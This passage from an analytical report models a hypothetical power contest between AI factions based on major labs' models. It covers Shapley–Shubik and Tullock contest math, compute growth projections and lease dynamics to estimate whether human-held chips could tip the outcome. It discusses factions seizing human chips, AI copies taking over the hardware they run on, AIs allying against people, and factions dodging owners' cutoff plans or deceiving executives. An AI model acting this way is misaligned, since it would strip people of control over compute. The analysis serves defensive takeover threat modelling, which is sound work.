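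Small holders have the most power when two large parties are equal. Shapley and Shubik point out that small shareholders then have more power per share than the large ones. Suppose two factions each have 40 percent of the compute and a very large number of small owners share the other 20 percent. If all the owners are put in random order, a small owner completes the majority whenever exactly one faction is in the first half, which happens half the time. The small owners together therefore have half the power with a fifth of the compute. Shapley and Shubik consider such a situation highly unstable, probably because either large party could gain so much by acquiring the small holdings. For the same reason, evenly matched factions would have the most to gain from seizing human-held chips.

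These indices assume a formal majority rule, but a contest between AIs has no such rule. They also treat every combination as equally likely, although some factions might never cooperate with each other or with people. Banzhaf warns that his measure captures only the power a voting system's rules give a voter, which may differ from the voter's actual ability to affect a given election.

### When extra compute only improves the odds

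A faction with slightly less compute than its rival might still win. Economists model this with a contest success function, which converts each side's resources into a chance of winning. The most common version comes from the economist Gordon Tullock:

p = x^m ÷ (x^m + y^m)

Here p is one side's chance of winning, x is its compute, y is the other side's compute, and m sets how much a lead in compute matters. At m = 1, the contest is like a raffle in which every H100e is one ticket. At higher values of m, a small lead counts for more. Hirshleifer notes in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (1989) that as m goes to infinity, the side with larger forces always wins. The rule b + h > a is therefore the extreme case of this formula.

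If people add 0.6 million H100e to the weaker fleet in the first worked case, that fleet grows from 1.190 million to 1.790 million H100e, more than the other fleet's 1.743 million, as the table shows.

| m | Weaker faction's chance before | Chance after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 45% | 50% |
| 1 | 41% | 51% |
| 2 | 32% | 51% |
| 4 | 18% | 53% |
| 20 | under 0.1% | 63% |

People could improve the weaker faction's chance of winning even without closing the gap. Adding only 0.3 million H100e would raise that chance from 18 to 35 percent at m = 4. In the second case, where one faction has 71 percent of compute and the other has 5 percent, the value of people's help depends on m. Their 24 percent would raise the weaker faction's chance from 7 to 29 percent at m = 1, but only from almost zero to 3 percent at m = 4.

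The formula also works for more than two factions. Each side's chance of winning is its x^m divided by the sum of x^m for all sides. If the systems of all five labs competed, adding 0.6 million H100e to the Anthropic-based faction would raise its chance from 19 to 27 percent at m = 1, and from 11 to 38 percent at m = 4.

Nobody has measured m for a conflict between AI systems. *Technologies of Conflict* (Jia and Skaperdas, 2011) reports little evidence even for human wars, partly because data on battles are scarce. *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation* (Hwang, 2009) fits contest functions to battles from seventeenth-century Europe and the Second World War, but there is no good reason to expect the same m for data centers as for armies. Hwang also cites the military scholar Stephen Biddle's argument that an army's tactics can make superior numbers almost irrelevant.

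Disputes between states give some reason to expect a low m. *Prediction, Proxies, and Power* (Carroll and Kenkel, 2019) found that the standard ratio of two states' military capabilities was barely better than random guessing at predicting the outcome of their disputes. A measure built from the same data with machine learning predicted outcomes far better. A ratio of two chip counts could be just as poor a guide as the standard military ratio. But states may avoid disputes that they expect to lose, which would make strength look less important than it is.

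One side may also have an advantage other than chips, such as being on the defensive. Jia and Skaperdas allow for this by multiplying each side's term in the formula by a weight. To have an even chance without any help from people, the weaker faction in the first case would need a weight about 1.5 times its rival's at m = 1, and 4.6 times its rival's at m = 4.

Hirshleifer proposes an alternative in which the chance of winning depends on the difference between the two sides' resources instead of their ratio:

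p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(k(y − x)))

Here e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718, and k plays a similar role to m. Hirshleifer expects the ratio version to suit a uniform battlefield where both sides have full information, and the difference version to suit conflicts where fighters have refuges, information is poor and victors tire. AI copies could hide on scattered machines, so the difference version may be more realistic for a contest between AI factions, but nobody has measured k either.

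The choice of formula matters if fleets grow. If both factions in the first case were ten times larger, people's 0.6 million H100e would raise the weaker one's chance only from 41 to 42 percent under the ratio formula with m = 1. Under the difference formula, the effect of those chips depends only on the absolute gap between the factions, so they would still matter a lot if the factions were nearly equal.

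### What older software costs

So far, a chip has counted the same whoever runs it. But people without access to a faction's model might have to run open-weight models, which may be less capable. Suppose that open models are L years behind, and that the compute needed to get a given result falls by a factor of g each year. A chip in human hands is then worth

g^(−L)

of the same chip in a faction's hands. Hirshleifer points out that a contest function can include a coefficient like this for the effectiveness of each side's resources.

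If open models are four months behind and efficiency improves threefold per year, people's chips count for 0.69 of their face value. If it improves sixfold per year, they count for 0.55. The 0.553 million H100e needed to close the gap therefore becomes 0.8 to 1.0 million, or 5 to 6 percent of the world's operating compute. These inputs are only assumptions, and a longer lag would cost much more:

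| Lag | Value of a human-held chip | H100e needed to close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 0.69 to 0.55 | 0.8 to 1.0 million |
| 1 year | 0.33 to 0.17 | 1.7 to 3.3 million |
| 2 years | 0.11 to 0.03 | 5.0 to 19.9 million |

With a lag of two years and sixfold progress, all 9.9 million human-held H100e would not be enough. The lag behind a faction could also be longer than the lag behind models that companies sell, since a faction may be running a better model that nobody outside has seen. The discount is valid only if more copies of a weaker model can make up for its lower quality, which may not be true for some work, such as finding a subtle flaw in a rival's defenses.

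The discount also reduces how much people can improve the odds. At m = 4, adding 0.6 million H100e would raise the weaker faction's chance from 18 percent to between 37 and 42 percent, compared with 53 percent without the discount.

People could avoid the discount by running copies of their ally's own model. Their chips would then work at full value, but the copies could try to take them over. To be useful in a contest, the copies would need network access and some freedom to act, and both would make a takeover easier. People might still be able to cut the power. They could keep more control by using open models for narrower jobs, such as checking software for security flaws, and giving the ally only the results, but the discount would still apply to those jobs.

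### Whether the factions would settle instead of fighting

Fighting destroys things that both sides want, so the factions might prefer to make a deal. Human-held compute would still matter, because each side's terms depend on how well it would do in a fight. Hirshleifer notes that p can also stand for a share of the prize. At m = 4, the prospect of getting 0.6 million H100e from people would raise the share the weaker faction could demand from 18 to 53 percent. People would benefit only if they negotiated a share of that gain before committing their chips and could enforce the agreement.

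Hwang cites two reasons the political scientist James Fearon gives for why rational leaders fail to settle. One is that they have private information, for example about their military strength. *AI prediction services and risks of war* explains that this gives leaders a reason to bluff to get better terms, which makes agreement harder. It cites evidence that states with reconnaissance satellites are significantly less likely to get into disputes with high casualties. A possible explanation is that better information makes peace easier, though the author has come to doubt this. AI factions could probably estimate how many chips their rivals have from satellite images and power records. They would find it harder to judge the quality of a rival's software, or which side people would take.

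Fearon's other reason is that the parties may be unable to commit to a deal. If one faction expects to become much stronger, its rival can't rely on its promise to respect today's terms and may prefer to fight now. Human-held compute could make this worse, because if people seem likely to join the weaker faction soon, the stronger one has a reason to attack before they do.

Contest theory does not settle whether peace would hold. Under the ratio formula, peace can't be an equilibrium, because when neither side commits anything to a conflict, either could win everything by committing the smallest amount. Under the difference formula, a tiny commitment brings only a tiny advantage, so peace can be stable if extra resources make little difference.

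The factions could also ally against people. If the two factions held 45 and 35 percent of compute and people held 20, the factions together would have 80 percent, and people would have little to bargain with beyond the damage they could do. People's position was much better at the end of 2025. Factions based on all five labs would together have had 6.1 million H100e, compared with people's 9.9 million. After the discount for a four-month lag, people's chips would have been equivalent to 5.4 to 6.8 million H100e, so the two sides would have been roughly even. The factions would therefore need to take over some of the companies that host them to gain a clear lead in compute.

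A deal between the factions might not last. If any two of three parties can impose an outcome on the third, the excluded party can always offer one of the others better terms. Suppose two factions agree to split everything equally and leave people with nothing. People could offer one of them 60 percent and keep 40. The excluded faction could then offer people 50. Any agreement is therefore open to counteroffers, whether it excludes people or includes them. Counteroffers also work only if the parties can trust them, which is the problem of commitment again.

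### Contests that end too quickly

A faction might win by surprise before anyone could bring more chips into use. In terms of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model of first strikes, human help could shorten the time the target needs to defend itself, but only if it arrives in time.

A 500-gigabyte model, about the size of Kimi K2.6, would take roughly seven minutes to copy to new machines over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. People would need much longer to agree that a contest had begun, choose a side and stop the work their customers were paying for. Owners could save time by deciding in advance when they would lend their chips or cut a faction off. They would have to keep those plans secret, since a faction that knew the conditions could avoid triggering them or stage a false alarm.

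Cutting off a faction may be faster than helping its rival, because switching off a data center does not require installing or testing anything. But a faction with copies elsewhere would survive, and many customers would lose service.

Surprise lowers m, because chip counts then do little to predict which side will win. At m = 0.5, an extra 0.6 million H100e would raise the weaker faction's chance of winning by only 5 percentage points. If the first strike failed, the contest could last for months, and m would probably rise. Human-held chips are therefore most useful if the factions can survive each other's first attacks.

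### Many owners with different plans

People hold their compute through many companies, governments and institutions. Each would bear all the losses from interrupting its own work, while everyone would share the benefit of a better outcome, so each has a reason to let others act. Military coalitions have the same problem. According to a summary by Poliscidata, the political scientists Kenkel and Ramsay find that a coalition's power is less than the sum of its members' capabilities, because partners leave the effort to others and compete among themselves.

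Only a small share of human-held compute would be needed, though. Closing the gap in the first case takes 0.8 to 1.0 million H100e after the discount for older software, or 8 to 10 percent of the 9.9 million that people hold. Google could supply that from the chips its AI lab doesn't use. But relying on one or two companies would make it easier for a faction to defeat the plan, because the faction would only have to deceive or win over a few executives.

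Disagreement about which faction to support would weaken people's influence on the contest more than low participation would. Suppose 60 percent of the chips people commit go to the weaker faction and 40 percent to the stronger one. Only 20 percent of the committed chips would narrow the gap, because the rest would cancel out. People would then have to commit 4 to 5 million H100e, or 40 to 50 percent of all the compute they hold. At an even split, no amount would be enough. Each faction would therefore have a strong reason to court some owners, even if it could never win over most of them.

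A joint command would help with both problems. Morey (2018) studied wars since 1816 and found that coalitions were more successful when their members gave up more control to a central command. Chip owners could likewise agree in advance to let one body decide which faction to support and when. That body would need authority over enough chips to affect the outcome, which would also make it the most valuable target for any faction that wanted to control those chips.

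## How fast the outside share shrinks as new clusters come online

The share of compute outside a faction can shrink in three ways. Dilution affects anyone who stops buying chips, because their fleet becomes a smaller part of a growing total. Concentration of ownership happens when a few large companies buy a larger share of new chips than they hold of existing ones. Concentration of use happens when AI labs run a growing share of the chips, whoever owns them.

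| Process | Share left after t years | Rate | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilution of a fixed reserve | s × g^(−t) | g = 2.6, or 4.6 in agentic inference capacity | 9 months, or under 6 |
| Concentration of ownership | o × c^t | c = 0.87 | 5 years |
| Concentration of use | 1 − u × (l ÷ g)^t | l = 4 and g = 3 | Just under 4 years |

Here s is the reserve's starting share, o is the starting share of all owners except the five hyperscalers, and u is the starting share that the labs use. Each year, the world's stock grows by a factor of g and the labs' compute by a factor of l, while owners outside the hyperscalers keep a fraction c of their share. In the last row, two labs start out using 20 percent.

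### How fast the world's stock grows

Epoch AI has published two growth rates for the amount of AI compute sold each quarter, not the total stock. The first is 3.3 times per year since 2022, with a 90 percent range from 2.7 to 4.1. The second, from a later analysis, is about 2.5 times per year since 2024. The higher rate includes 2023, when quarterly sales grew roughly sixfold after the release of ChatGPT and the H100, so the lower rate is a better guide to the next year or two.

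The stock grows at a different rate from sales because it includes everything sold earlier. When sales growth slows, the stock's growth takes a few years to come down to the same rate.

| Year | H100e sold | Stock at end of year | Growth of stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.3 million | 1.6 million | 5.6 times |
| 2024 | 5.3 million | 6.9 million | 4.4 times |
| 2025 | 13 million | 20 million | 2.9 times |
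| 2026, projected | 33 million | 53 million | 2.6 times |
| 2027, projected | 82 million | 135 million | 2.6 times |

The projections assume that annual sales keep growing 2.5 times per year. They are consistent with the 2.6-fold growth that Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports for the year to mid-2026. Sales growth may be slowing further, but the apparent slowdown is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips arrive in volume.

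The compute forecast that AI Futures Project published with its *AI 2027* scenario in April 2025 has been somewhat low so far. AI Futures Project expected the stock to grow 2.25 times per year, from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027. The starting point was close to Epoch AI's quarterly estimates, which add up to about 9.6 million by then. At the forecast rate, the stock would have reached 18 million at the end of 2025, but the actual figure was about 20 million. For September 2026, the forecast rate gives 34 million, while extrapolation from sales growth gives about 39 million. If growth continues at 2.6 times per year, the stock will pass 100 million several months early and end 2027 about a third above the forecast.

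### A reserve that stops growing

Suppose people hold 10 percent of the world's compute and buy no more chips. If the stock grows 2.6 times per year, their share falls to 3.8 percent after one year and 1.5 percent after two. It halves every

ln 2 ÷ ln 2.6 ≈ 0.73 years

or about 9 months. In agentic inference capacity, which grew 4.6 times over the same year, the reserve falls to 2.2 percent after one year and halves in under 6 months.

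The faster rate probably won't last, because the agentic capacity of newly sold chips grew only 3.3-fold over that year. If it keeps growing at that rate, growth in total agentic capacity will slow toward 3.3-fold a year, just as growth in the H100e stock has slowed toward the growth rate of sales.

A reserve that grows by a factor of r each year has a share of s × (r ÷ g)^t after t years, so its share stays constant only if r equals g. A government with 2 million H100e at the end of 2025, or 10 percent of the stock, would have needed another 3.2 million to keep that share through 2026. That is about 1.3 million Nvidia B200s, which would cost $47 billion at Epoch AI's assumed price of $37,000 per chip, excluding buildings and power.

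### Who buys the new chips

Most owners do keep buying, so they lose share much more slowly. In Epoch AI's quarterly data, the five hyperscalers' rise from 63 to 71 percent took 1.75 years. Everyone else's share fell from 37 to 29 percent, which gives a halving time of

1.75 × ln 2 ÷ ln(37 ÷ 29) ≈ 5 years

Over the same period, these other owners' compute grew about sixfold, from roughly 0.9 million to 5.8 million H100e. The halving time is uncertain because their share changed little relative to the possible errors in measuring it. An error of one percentage point at each end of the period could put the halving time anywhere from 4 to 7 years.

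Public owners have been losing share for longer. The figures in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* imply that the share of compute that companies did not own halved every three to four years between 2019 and 2025, though this rate is rough because the dataset is small.

The trend could also reverse quickly, because most of the world's chips are new. If an owner starts with a share s of the stock and buys a share m of the new chips, its share after one year is

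(s + m × (g − 1)) ÷ g

At g = 2.6, chips added during the year make up 62 percent of the year-end stock, so m matters more than s.

Nvidia's smaller customers led its growth in the quarter to January 2026, when the hyperscalers' share of its data center revenue fell to about 53 percent. Nvidia supplies nearly two thirds of the world's compute. If the other vendors kept selling to the same mix of customers as before, the hyperscalers received about 66 percent of all new compute that quarter. A full year at that rate would lower their share of installed compute from 71 to 68 percent, reversing more than a third of their gain since early 2024.

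National programs could also gain share. They bought an estimated 1.3 million H100e in 2025, which was about 10 percent of all new compute that year but only 6 to 7 percent of the total stock. If they kept buying at that rate, they would hold between 8 and 9 percent of the stock a year later.

Google's purchases, by contrast, tend to raise the hyperscalers' share. Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled in the third quarter of 2026, and Google probably keeps most of those chips. The shipments were about a quarter of the all-vendor total, which is 7.9 million H100e when estimated from sales growth. Because smaller Nvidia customers and TPUs were both growing, the hyperscalers' share could have risen or fallen in 2026.

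### The labs' growing use

A faction's reach depends more on which lab uses the chips than on who owns them. To illustrate how fast use could concentrate, Epoch AI supposes that the top two labs start with 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple their own compute each year while the world's total triples. Their share would then grow by a third each year, reaching 40 percent after 2.4 years and 80 percent after 4.8.

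Twenty percent is close to the share that OpenAI and Anthropic had at the end of 2025. The fourfold rate is based on the growth of OpenAI, which tripled its power capacity in 2024 and again in 2025 while its chips became more efficient. The next table shows how much compute would remain outside the two labs at different growth rates.

| Years from start | Labs 4×, world 3× | Labs 4×, world 2.6× | Labs 3×, world 2.6× |
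|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 73% | 69% | 77% |
| 2 | 64% | 53% | 73% |
| 3 | 53% | 27% | 69% |
| 4 | 37% | None | 65% |
| 5 | 16% | None | 59% |

Unlike dilution, this process speeds up. In the first column, the outside share falls from 80 to 40 percent in 3.8 years, then halves again in only one more year. The middle column stops in the fourth year because the labs would need more chips than exist. Before then, the labs would have to slow their growth to the world's rate or pay for a faster build-out.

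OpenAI's growth may already be slowing. It forecast internally that it would reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts at the end of the year, its power capacity will have grown 2.5-fold per year since 2025, instead of threefold. If each gigawatt still yields a third more compute every year, OpenAI would have nearly 20 million H100e. Its share of the world's operating compute would rise from 11 percent to about 14 percent if the total grows threefold per year, or 18 percent if it grows 2.6-fold. *AI 2027* forecast that the largest two or three developers would have shares of 15 to 20 percent. If that range applies to each developer separately, OpenAI's plan is roughly in line with it.

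Anthropic may be growing faster. Its annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and its compute spending reportedly rose from about $3 billion to $6 billion between the first and second quarters. Epoch AI warns that two or three years of data aren't enough to establish a stable trend for either lab. It also doesn't know how fast the labs inside Google and Meta are growing.

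If the compute of all five large labs did grow a third faster than the world's, the human-held share would shrink much more quickly. From 62 percent at the end of 2025, when the five labs held the other 38 percent, it would halve in about two years and fall to 20 percent in 2.6 years.

The labs are also starting to buy their own hardware. Klein (2026), in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, quotes Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, which describes buying some equipment directly and running it in leased buildings to reduce the company's dependence on cloud providers. No cloud company could lock out a faction running on those machines, though a landlord or power company might still be able to cut the electricity.

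### How a lease can move compute within a month

Building a large data center takes up to two years, but an existing one can change users in weeks. On May 6, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would use all of SpaceX's Colossus 1. Epoch AI estimates the site's capacity at 276,000 H100e, slightly below the 300,000 in its newsletter, and assumes that Anthropic was using it by June 1. The lease gave Anthropic 23 percent more compute than it had at the end of 2025, without adding any chips to the world's stock.

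The lease runs through May 2029, but either company can end it with 90 days' notice, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO*, which draws on SpaceX's stock market filing. The same chips could therefore move to another user long before anyone finished a replacement site.

Colossus 1 was about 1 percent of the roughly 25 million H100e running in mid-2026, but it was large compared with the gaps between labs. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had 553,000 H100e more than Anthropic, and transferring a cluster the size of Colossus 1 to Anthropic would have closed half the gap.

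SpaceXAI is itself one of the five large labs, so the lease moved compute between two possible factions and did not reduce the amount people held. A similar deal with a neocloud that served ordinary businesses would have reduced it. Such deals may become more attractive to owners, because prices for GPU time rose about 30 percent in early 2026 and Epoch AI expects a shortage of compute for long-running agents if current trends continue. A company or university might plan to keep its chips for an emergency and then find that a lab will pay far more for them than its current users do.

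### Clusters due in 2027

The June 2026 edition of Epoch AI's projections for individual data centers shows about 14.5 million H100e starting up during 2027.

| Owner | New compute (H100e) | Main sites | Listed users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 3.7 million | Hyperion | Meta |
| Google | 2.6 million | Goodnight and five smaller expansions | Google |
| Microsoft | 1.9 million | Abilene expansion, Fairwater Wisconsin | Microsoft, with OpenAI sharing Fairwater |
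| G42 | 1.8 million | Stargate UAE | OpenAI |
| Neoclouds | 1.0 million | Sines, Helios, Lake Mariner | Microsoft, Anthropic, G42 |
| Amazon | 0.5 million | Ridgeland | Anthropic |
| Oracle | 0.3 million | Stargate Shackelford | OpenAI |
| Not listed | 2.8 million | QTS Cedar Rapids and two smaller sites | Not listed |

The five hyperscalers own 62 percent of this new compute. If they also own all the sites with no listed owner, their share is 81 percent. Their current share, 71 percent, is in the middle of that range, so we can't tell from the list whether ownership will become more concentrated.

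The five large labs or their parent companies are listed as users of about 65 percent of the new compute, counting sites they share with others. G42's site in Abu Dhabi and Nscale's in Portugal add to the compute that hyperscalers don't own, but OpenAI will use the first and Microsoft the second. National programs and neoclouds can therefore slow the concentration of ownership without increasing the amount of compute that the large AI companies don't use.

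The biggest unknown is which customer will rent the QTS Cedar Rapids campus. The campus is projected to have 3.5 million H100e in November 2027, about 3 percent of the world's compute by then. That is close to the 3.5 percent tipping share in the example of OpenAI and Anthropic, so who rents it could matter as much as a modest reserve.

Very large sites should stay important even as the world's total AI compute grows. Epoch AI finds that the record for compute in a single data center has grown 3.3 times per year since August 2024, with simulated rates from 2.3 to 5.1. That is at least as fast as the recent growth in the world total. However, Epoch expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027.

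The projections have wide margins. For most sites, the researchers see only an 80 percent chance that the true compute is within a factor of 1.5 of their estimate and the true date within six months. About 6 million of the 14.5 million H100e, including all of Hyperion, are due on the last day of the period, and delays are more likely than early openings. The list is also incomplete. It covered only 26 percent of the world's compute in March 2026, and 14.5 million H100e is less than a fifth of what buyers would acquire in 2027 at current growth. It includes five more Stargate sites intended for OpenAI but projects no compute for them, so its figure for OpenAI's additions is probably too low.

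### What could slow the build-out

Money is the most visible limit. Klein calculates that the five hyperscalers and SpaceX were investing at an annual rate of $1 trillion in the third quarter of 2026, three times the rate at the start of 2025. In June Epoch AI projected that before the end of the year the hyperscalers would be spending more than the cash their businesses generate. They can borrow to continue, and a later study of Anthropic's build-out concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. But spending can't keep growing at this rate for long unless the economy grows much faster.

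If spending on chips stopped growing, the outside share would still shrink, but more slowly. Chips deliver about 30 percent more compute per dollar each year, so with flat spending after 2026, sales would rise from 33 million H100e in 2026 to 43 million in 2027 and 55 million in 2028. The total stock would grow by a factor of 1.8 in 2027 and 1.6 in 2028. A reserve that stayed the same size would therefore fall from 10 percent of the stock to 3.5 percent by the end of 2028.

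Memory also limits how quickly new chips can be made. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor, as the bottlenecks on chip production in 2025. By May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, memory made up nearly two thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components. A shortage slows the decline in existing owners' share, but it probably makes it harder for small buyers to get more chips, since the largest customers can commit money years in advance to secure supply.

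Electricity seems to limit compute less strictly. The record for power at a single site has doubled every 10 months, compared with every 7 months for compute, because newer chips do more computation per watt.

### A countdown for a 10 percent reserve

Suppose people set aside 10 percent of the world's compute, and the weaker of two factions needs 3.5 percent to overtake the stronger. If the factions grow at the same rate as the world, the tipping share stays at 3.5 percent while the reserve's share falls. The reserve stops being large enough after

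t = ln(s ÷ τ) ÷ ln(g ÷ r)

years, where τ is the tipping share. With s = 10 percent, τ = 3.5 percent, g = 2.6 and a fixed reserve (r = 1), t is 1.1 years, or about 13 months. In agentic inference capacity, with g = 4.6, it is about 8 months.

| Change to the basic case | Months until the reserve is too small |
|---|---|
| None | 13 |
| Agentic capacity, growing 4.6 times per year | 8 |
| Agentic capacity, growing 3.3 times per year | 11 |
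| Agentic capacity growing 4.6 times, and the reserve is all older chips | 3 |
| Spending on AI chips stops growing | 24 |
| The reserve starts at 20 percent | 22 |
| The reserve grows 1.5 times per year | 23 |
| The reserve doubles every year | 48 |
| People run models four months behind the factions' | 6 to 9 |
| The weaker faction leases a site like Colossus 1 | 22 |
| The stronger faction leases it | 8 |

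In the row for older chips, the reserve starts at 5 percent, on the assumption that these chips provide only half the agentic capacity expected from their H100e count. In the row for older models, people need 5 to 6 percent of the world's compute, rather than 3.5 percent, to close the gap.

Doubling the human-held reserve extends the time it could tip the contest by only about 9 months, because a fixed reserve's share of compute halves in that period. Halving the gap between the factions also adds about 9 months, which is why a single lease changes that time so much. Steadily adding to the reserve keeps it large enough to tip the contest for longer than a one-time increase does.

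All of these cases except the two leases hold the tipping share constant, but the labs' compute has been growing faster than the world's. If both factions quadruple their compute each year, the gap between them also quadruples each year. The reserve of 1.6 million H100e, 10 percent of the operating stock at the end of 2025, would then cover the gap for about 9 months. The world's growth rate doesn't affect this result, which depends only on the sizes of the reserve and the gap.

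Outside compute could also remain large enough to tip the balance for much longer if the weaker faction catches up. Suppose OpenAI's compute grows fourfold per year and Anthropic's fivefold. The gap widens to about 1 million H100e after a year, then closes as Anthropic overtakes OpenAI after about 20 months. The same 1.6 million H100e could tip the balance for nearly two years, although it would have to go to OpenAI once Anthropic was ahead.
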